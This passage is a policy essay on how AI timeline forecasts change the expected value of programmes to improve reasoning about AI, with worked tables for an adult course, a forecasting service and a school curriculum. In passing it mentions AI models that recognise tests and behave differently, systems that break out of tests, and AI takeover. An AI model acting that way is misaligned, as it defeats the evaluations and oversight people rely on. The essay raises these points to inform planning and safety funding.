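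Finnveden suspected that AI would improve faster at creating dangerous technologies than at working out policies to deal with them, because developers can train a model quickly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while nobody can check within a day whether a treaty was wise. Events since then fit that suspicion, with AI now proving famous theorems while AI forecasters still underestimate the speed of AI progress.

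Supporters can reply that some useful tools have already arrived, and sooner than expected. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably done so. The reply is strongest for short-range forecasts and corrections of fact, and weaker for conditional forecasts and strategic advice, which matter more for AI policy.

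Developers could also try to speed up progress on the helpful abilities. A reader of Goldhaber's work asked whether anyone can make AI wise about subjects with little data without also making it more capable in general, which might bring the danger closer. In response to this problem, Finnveden suggests focusing on drawing out abilities that models already have, through better instructions, tests and ways of combining their answers. The programs around AI forecasters do this. Finnveden argues that a dangerous AI could use its hidden abilities anyway, so people lose little by learning to use them first.

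Governments can also save time by preparing early. Suppose AI good enough to advise on AI policy arrives in 2029, the decisive choices come in 2031, and a government needs three years to test an AI adviser, write rules for its use and get officials used to it. If the government waits for the good version, it will be ready in 2032, a year too late. If it starts in 2027 with a weaker one, it will be ready in 2030 and can switch to the better model.

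That plan works only if trust in the old model can carry over to the new one, because the model that officials began with will be long out of date by the end of a three-year test. People accept new medicines without having experience of each one because they trust the system of trials and regulators. Unlike drugs, however, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so the testers would need methods that still work on such models.

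Advice from AI could matter a great deal even if it came late. Shulman expects the most dangerous period to begin when AI automates the work of improving AI, and thinks that having two years rather than two months for some of the safety work at that point could make an enormous difference. An AI adviser that arrived then and persuaded a few leaders to slow down would have very little time to be useful, but each month it gained would be worth far more than a month gained earlier. It wouldn't have to persuade the public first. Kristersson and Kyle started using chatbots without waiting for anyone to test them as advisers, which shows that leaders can adopt such a tool quickly and may know little about it when they do.

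## How AI timelines change the expected value

Whether the sixth premise holds depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. At best, we can estimate how much a programme is worth given the chance that AI arrives before the programme takes effect.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was causing roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Within days, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would be at least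 as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work.

The group had been moving in this direction all year, but more gradually. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast a less demanding milestone, AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. This suggests that either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

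*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) gives reasons to discount the estimate. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Staff reports of enormous productivity gains are also hard to believe. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40 per cent of the team to keep using the newest AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli's best point is that METR studied only AI research. Its findings are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an AI that excels at research would become equally good at everything else, and people with long timelines usually expect the delay to come at that stage.

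The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) shortened his timeline in the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that AI far beyond human ability was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would speed up its own development enough to overtake human experts before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

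Informed people therefore disagree by more than a decade about the most likely date, and many of them are very unsure of their own answers. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that planners should take the whole range of dates seriously instead of picking a side. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within three years and another 10 per cent that it would take more than a century. By transformative AI he meant, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

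### The price of a delay

Ord gave the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach readers. He thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time, so the book has 80 per cent of the expected value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. A quicker project that would otherwise be slightly worse might now be better, but one that would do half as much good would still be worse. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

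By the same calculation, delay reduces a programme's value much more under Kokotajlo's March forecast, which Ord divided by US presidential term. The forecast gave a 28 per cent chance that AI as good as the top experts would arrive in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A programme that starts working in January 2033 keeps only the value from the last two periods, or 37 per cent. To match an immediate programme, it has to do about 2.7 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.37).

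Most programmes don't switch on at full strength on a single day. Some fade, and others build up slowly. Their value can be written as

value = B × Σ P(t) × S(t) × L(t)

B, the full benefit, is how much the programme would reduce AI risk at full strength. P(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives in year t, and S(t) is the share of the full benefit in force that year. L(t) is leverage, or how much good a given effort does if AI arrives that year, compared with other years. Σ adds up the results for every year.

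### A course, a forecasting service and a school curriculum

Suppose a government is considering three programmes at the start of 2027. The first is a one-off course for adults, which could start immediately and whose effect would halve every two years. At that rate, 63 per cent of the effect would remain after 16 months, close to the roughly 61 per cent that Bishop's students kept across the four rules they had clearly learned. The second is a forecasting service for officials, which would take two years to set up and then work at full strength for as long as it was funded. The third is a school curriculum, which would start at the ordinary pace, so its first pupils would turn 18 in 2034. Assume for now that pupils never forget what they learned.

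Both March forecasts need adjusting because most of a year has passed without transformative AI. If the probability was spread evenly over the early months, about 8 percentage points of Kokotajlo's forecast and 3 of Ord's covered the time before January 2027. The table removes those points and scales up the rest. Neither forecast gives probabilities for every date after 2036, so the split between the later periods is rough.

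| AI arrives | Chance, Ord | Chance, Kokotajlo (March) | Course in force | Service in force | Curriculum in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 7% | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029–2032 | 19% | 38% | 27% | 100% | 0% |
| 2033–2036 | 18% | 14% | 7% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 2037–2046 | 16% | 12% | 1% | 100% | 14% |
| 2047–2066 | 13% | 7% | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| After 2066 | 27% | 7% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

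With leverage set at 1 for every year, each programme's value is the chance of each period multiplied by the share in force. For the course on Kokotajlo's forecast, that is

0.22 × 0.72 + 0.38 × 0.27 + 0.14 × 0.07 + 0.12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.27

The November forecasts make a third case worth trying. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives in 2027, 30 per cent in 2028 and 20 per cent later, with the later part spread out as Kokotajlo had it in March. The programmes then keep these shares of their full benefit:

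| Programme | Ord | Kokotajlo (March) | November case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult course | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Forecasting service | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| School curriculum | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The service has a much higher expected value than the course on both March forecasts, but a much lower one in the November case. The decision depends on the chance that AI arrives after the end of 2028, when the service would be ready, so it doesn't require choosing between 2035 and 2060. The service does better if that chance is above roughly 47 per cent; otherwise, the course does.

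Speed also matters much more in the November case. If the course started six months late, it would keep 48% of its benefit instead of 63%.

### What the figures assume

These figures assume that each programme would have the same full benefit, so they compare only timing. The course would match the service's expected value if its full benefit were eight times as large on Ord's forecast, or three times as large on Kokotajlo's March forecast. There is no good evidence that the course's benefit is that much larger, since public opinion often fails to change policy. But officials often ignore forecasts too, and opening the service early would have no benefit if nobody used it.

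The service's value also depends on how long it stays open. American intelligence agencies closed their forecasting programme, and another government might do the same. If the service closed at the end of 2036, after eight years of operation, its value would fall from 0.93 to 0.37 on Ord's forecast and from 0.78 to 0.52 on Kokotajlo's. It would still have a higher value than the course on both forecasts, but only a slightly higher value than the school curriculum on Ord's.

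The curriculum's score is too high. On Ord's forecast, about three quarters of the score comes from the chance that AI arrives after 2066, by which time most adults would have taken the lessons. The score also assumes that people remember all of a course from age 15 when they are 60, but that adults forget half of theirs in two years. If pupils forgot at the same rate as adults, only about 35 per cent of the effect would remain when they turned 18, and the lessons would never provide more than 2 per cent of their full benefit. The curriculum's value would fall from 0.32 to 0.012 on Ord's forecast and from 0.11 to 0.006 on Kokotajlo's. Repeating the lessons throughout adult life might prevent this loss, but would make the programme much more expensive.

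No government could teach the course to every adult in January 2027. If it reached 5 per cent of them, and its benefit shrank in proportion, its value would be 0.006 on Ord's forecast and 0.014 on Kokotajlo's. At that reach, and if pupils forget as fast as adults, the curriculum does twice as well as the course on Ord's forecast and less than half as well on Kokotajlo's. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the AI timeline, although both values are so small that a government might reasonably want neither.

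A course whose effect fades quickly might do more good if the government waited to run it until transformative AI was close. On Ord's forecast, a course in 2027 would have most of its effect in years when transformative AI probably won't arrive. But it is hard to know when to begin. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up before events are under way, which would leave time only for hurried and clumsy responses. The government could prepare the materials and train the teachers now, then run the course at the first serious sign that transformative AI is near.

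### When effort does the most good

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that the timing of a piece of work can change its value tenfold. Specific research on a distant danger may be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because researchers can't yet see the danger clearly and may study the wrong problem. He called this nearsightedness. But it might be ten times better to do some things early, such as correcting a movement's direction, improving people's skills or recruiting supporters who will recruit others.

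Ord's essay favours improving skills early, but only if the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep. A course in reasoning that loses half its effect every two years doesn't qualify. Ord also assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. If the movement grows by 20 per cent a year, that takes about 25 years. The hour would become about nine hours in 12 years, and only about two in four years. The argument for starting with general preparation was therefore much stronger in 2014 than it is now.

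Others argue that effort does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that this leaves out the value of what a successful effort would save. The note separates two ways to do good:

value of preventing a takeover = fall in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without one

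value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding a takeover

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent, and a future without one would on average be worth 27 per cent of the best possible future. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. Raising the value of a future without a takeover by one point adds 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.007. If both were equally easy, improving the future would do more than twice as much good. Someone who thought a future without a takeover would almost certainly be wonderful would reach the opposite conclusion.

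Forethought thinks that work to prevent a takeover does the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. People who can start immediately should focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part, because spending large sums well takes time. Work to improve the future probably does the most good if AI takes more than ten years. Forethought counts better public reasoning as a way of improving the future, which would favour slower programmes. But if Finnveden is right that a takeover would most likely happen because somebody underestimated the danger, better reasoning would also help to prevent one.

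Leverage would have to vary a lot with AI's arrival date to change the ranking of the three programmes. On both March forecasts, the order would stay the same if effort did twice as much good when AI arrived before 2037 as when it arrived later, or the reverse. On Ord's forecast, the course would overtake the curriculum only if effort did about three times as much good when AI arrived before 2037. On Kokotajlo's, the curriculum would overtake the course only if effort did about two and a half times as much good when AI arrived after 2036.

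Forethought's rough estimates don't suggest differences that large, although they cover only part of leverage. Two researchers each estimated the value of a future without a takeover if AI research became fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, on a scale where 1 is certainty of a nearly ideal future. One gave 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both rated 2035 highest. They expected extreme concentration of power to be more likely if AI came early, and authoritarian governments to have more influence if it came late. Each researcher's highest estimate was less than twice their lowest. Their estimates for the same date differed by a factor of three to five, and they wrote that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

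### If governments or companies slow AI down

The November forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate measures, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. ("TED-AI" is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything.) The panel members' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up.

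Adding the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's makes the median date seven to nine months later, which matters a good deal to a service that needs two years. In Oscar's example, the chance that such AI is still absent at the end of 2028 rises from about 20 to about 40 per cent, which would double the value of work whose benefits come after that. In the November case, the forecasting service's expected value would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. If the remaining chance were split into 35 per cent for 2027 and 25 per cent for 2028, the course's expected value would fall from 0.63 to 0.50. The course would still be ahead, but a slightly longer delay would put the service in front.

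The programmes might also affect the chance of a slowdown. A quick course or a well-timed briefing that persuaded legislators to delay AI by two years would give slower programmes time to work. It would be worth far more than its own score suggests, because it would raise the scores of the other programmes. But if the sceptics about AI risk are right, better reasoning might persuade the same legislators that a slowdown was unnecessary. The panel expected a long slowdown to require government action, and thought governments more likely to act after a disaster caused by AI, so they may learn about the risk from a disaster rather than from a course.

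### If the important choices come later

The model counts only what is in place when transformative AI arrives, as if every important choice were made that year. People would still have to decide afterwards who controls the new systems, what to do with them and how to share the gains. Forethought lists many later challenges, including war, power grabs, damage to public knowledge and permanently adopting somebody's badly chosen values.

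Suppose the important choices in the November case are spread evenly over the five years after AI arrives. If AI arrives in the middle of 2027, the service opens 18 months later and is available for three and a half of those five years. Its overall value rises from 0.20 to 0.82. The course's value falls from 0.63 to 0.30, because its effect keeps fading while the choices continue. The service overtakes the course if the choices are spread over more than about 20 months. The curriculum barely benefits, because its first pupils would still be children at the end of a five-year period that began in 2027 or 2028.

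There are good reasons to doubt that people would have five years. Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that were due to produce results after it arrives. By then, AI might be making far better forecasts than the officials' service, so the only lasting benefit would be the officials' habit of using forecasts. People may also lose the ability to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date when AI gains a certain ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. The point of no return is the date that matters for public reasoning, and it could come years after the AI whose arrival most forecasts predict, or very soon after it.

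Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If such an AI had the wrong goals, better public reasoning might have only months to help. But if AI takes over the economy gradually under human control, a programme to improve public reasoning could still do a lot of good even if it starts late. A funder who expects the gradual path should therefore be less put off by short timelines.

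### The same money spent on AI directly

Even a well-timed programme may be a poor use of money if the same money could do more in AI safety or AI policy. In an invented example, a funder can spend £10 million on either the forecasting service or a team that tests AI systems before companies release them. Each would reduce the risk by the same amount if everything worked.

For the service to succeed, it must produce good forecasts about AI (50 per cent), officials must act on them (20 per cent) and the new decisions must make things safer (70 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 7 per cent chance of success. For the testers to succeed, they must find a serious fault (50 per cent), the company must respond (40 per cent) and its response must reduce the risk (80 per cent), which gives a 16 per cent chance. The testers can start at once, but the service loses some of its value to the two-year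 delay. The testers therefore do about two and a half times as much good as the service on Ord's forecast, three times as much on Kokotajlo's March forecast and 11 times as much in the November case.

This calculation omits the usual argument for broad interventions, which is that good forecasts might improve many decisions. If the service had the same chance of improving each of three equally important decisions, it would do more good than the testers on Ord's forecast and slightly more on Kokotajlo's. In the November case, the testers would still do nearly four times as much good as the service. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for broad work more than the case for targeted work, unless the broad work is very quick.

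Ord's 2014 essay suggests the same conclusion for a different reason. He recommended general preparation for the first decade, which ended in 2024, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that, when people would see the dangers more clearly. Researchers can now study systems that break out of tests, so targeted work is much less likely to address an imaginary problem. In 2026 Ord added that direct work on AI safety and policy is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes it more valuable now. He thinks this neglect matters more in some cases than the chance of finishing too late.

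Targeted work also brings some of the benefits of broad work. A reader of the 2014 essay pointed out that interesting research attracts capable people to a cause, while endless discussion about research attracts people who like discussion. Trying to solve a real problem also teaches researchers things they would not learn from planning.

A large funder may still have a reason to pay for both. Forethought expects that if AI comes soon, there will be a shortage of skilled people rather than money, because nobody can train thousands of new researchers in a year. Once every good testing team has enough money, another £10 million for testing may achieve very little. The forecasting service might then do more good with it, provided it didn't hire the same people. This argument applies only to the money left after those teams are funded, and it is no reason for a talented safety researcher to switch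 to teaching reasoning.

Ord recommends that people who want the arrival of AI to go well pursue a mix of projects, some suited to an early arrival and some to a late one. He thinks the world is doing too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. Mowshowitz put the chance that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under half. He likewise thinks a good plan must work if such AI arrives that year and must not collapse if it doesn't.

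A slow programme could meet both conditions by opening in stages. If the forecasting service could provide a quarter of its benefit by April 2027, using existing forecasters and a few willing officials, its value in the November case would rise from 0.20 to 0.37. On Ord's forecast it would rise by less than 0.02, because the service would probably be ready in time anyway.
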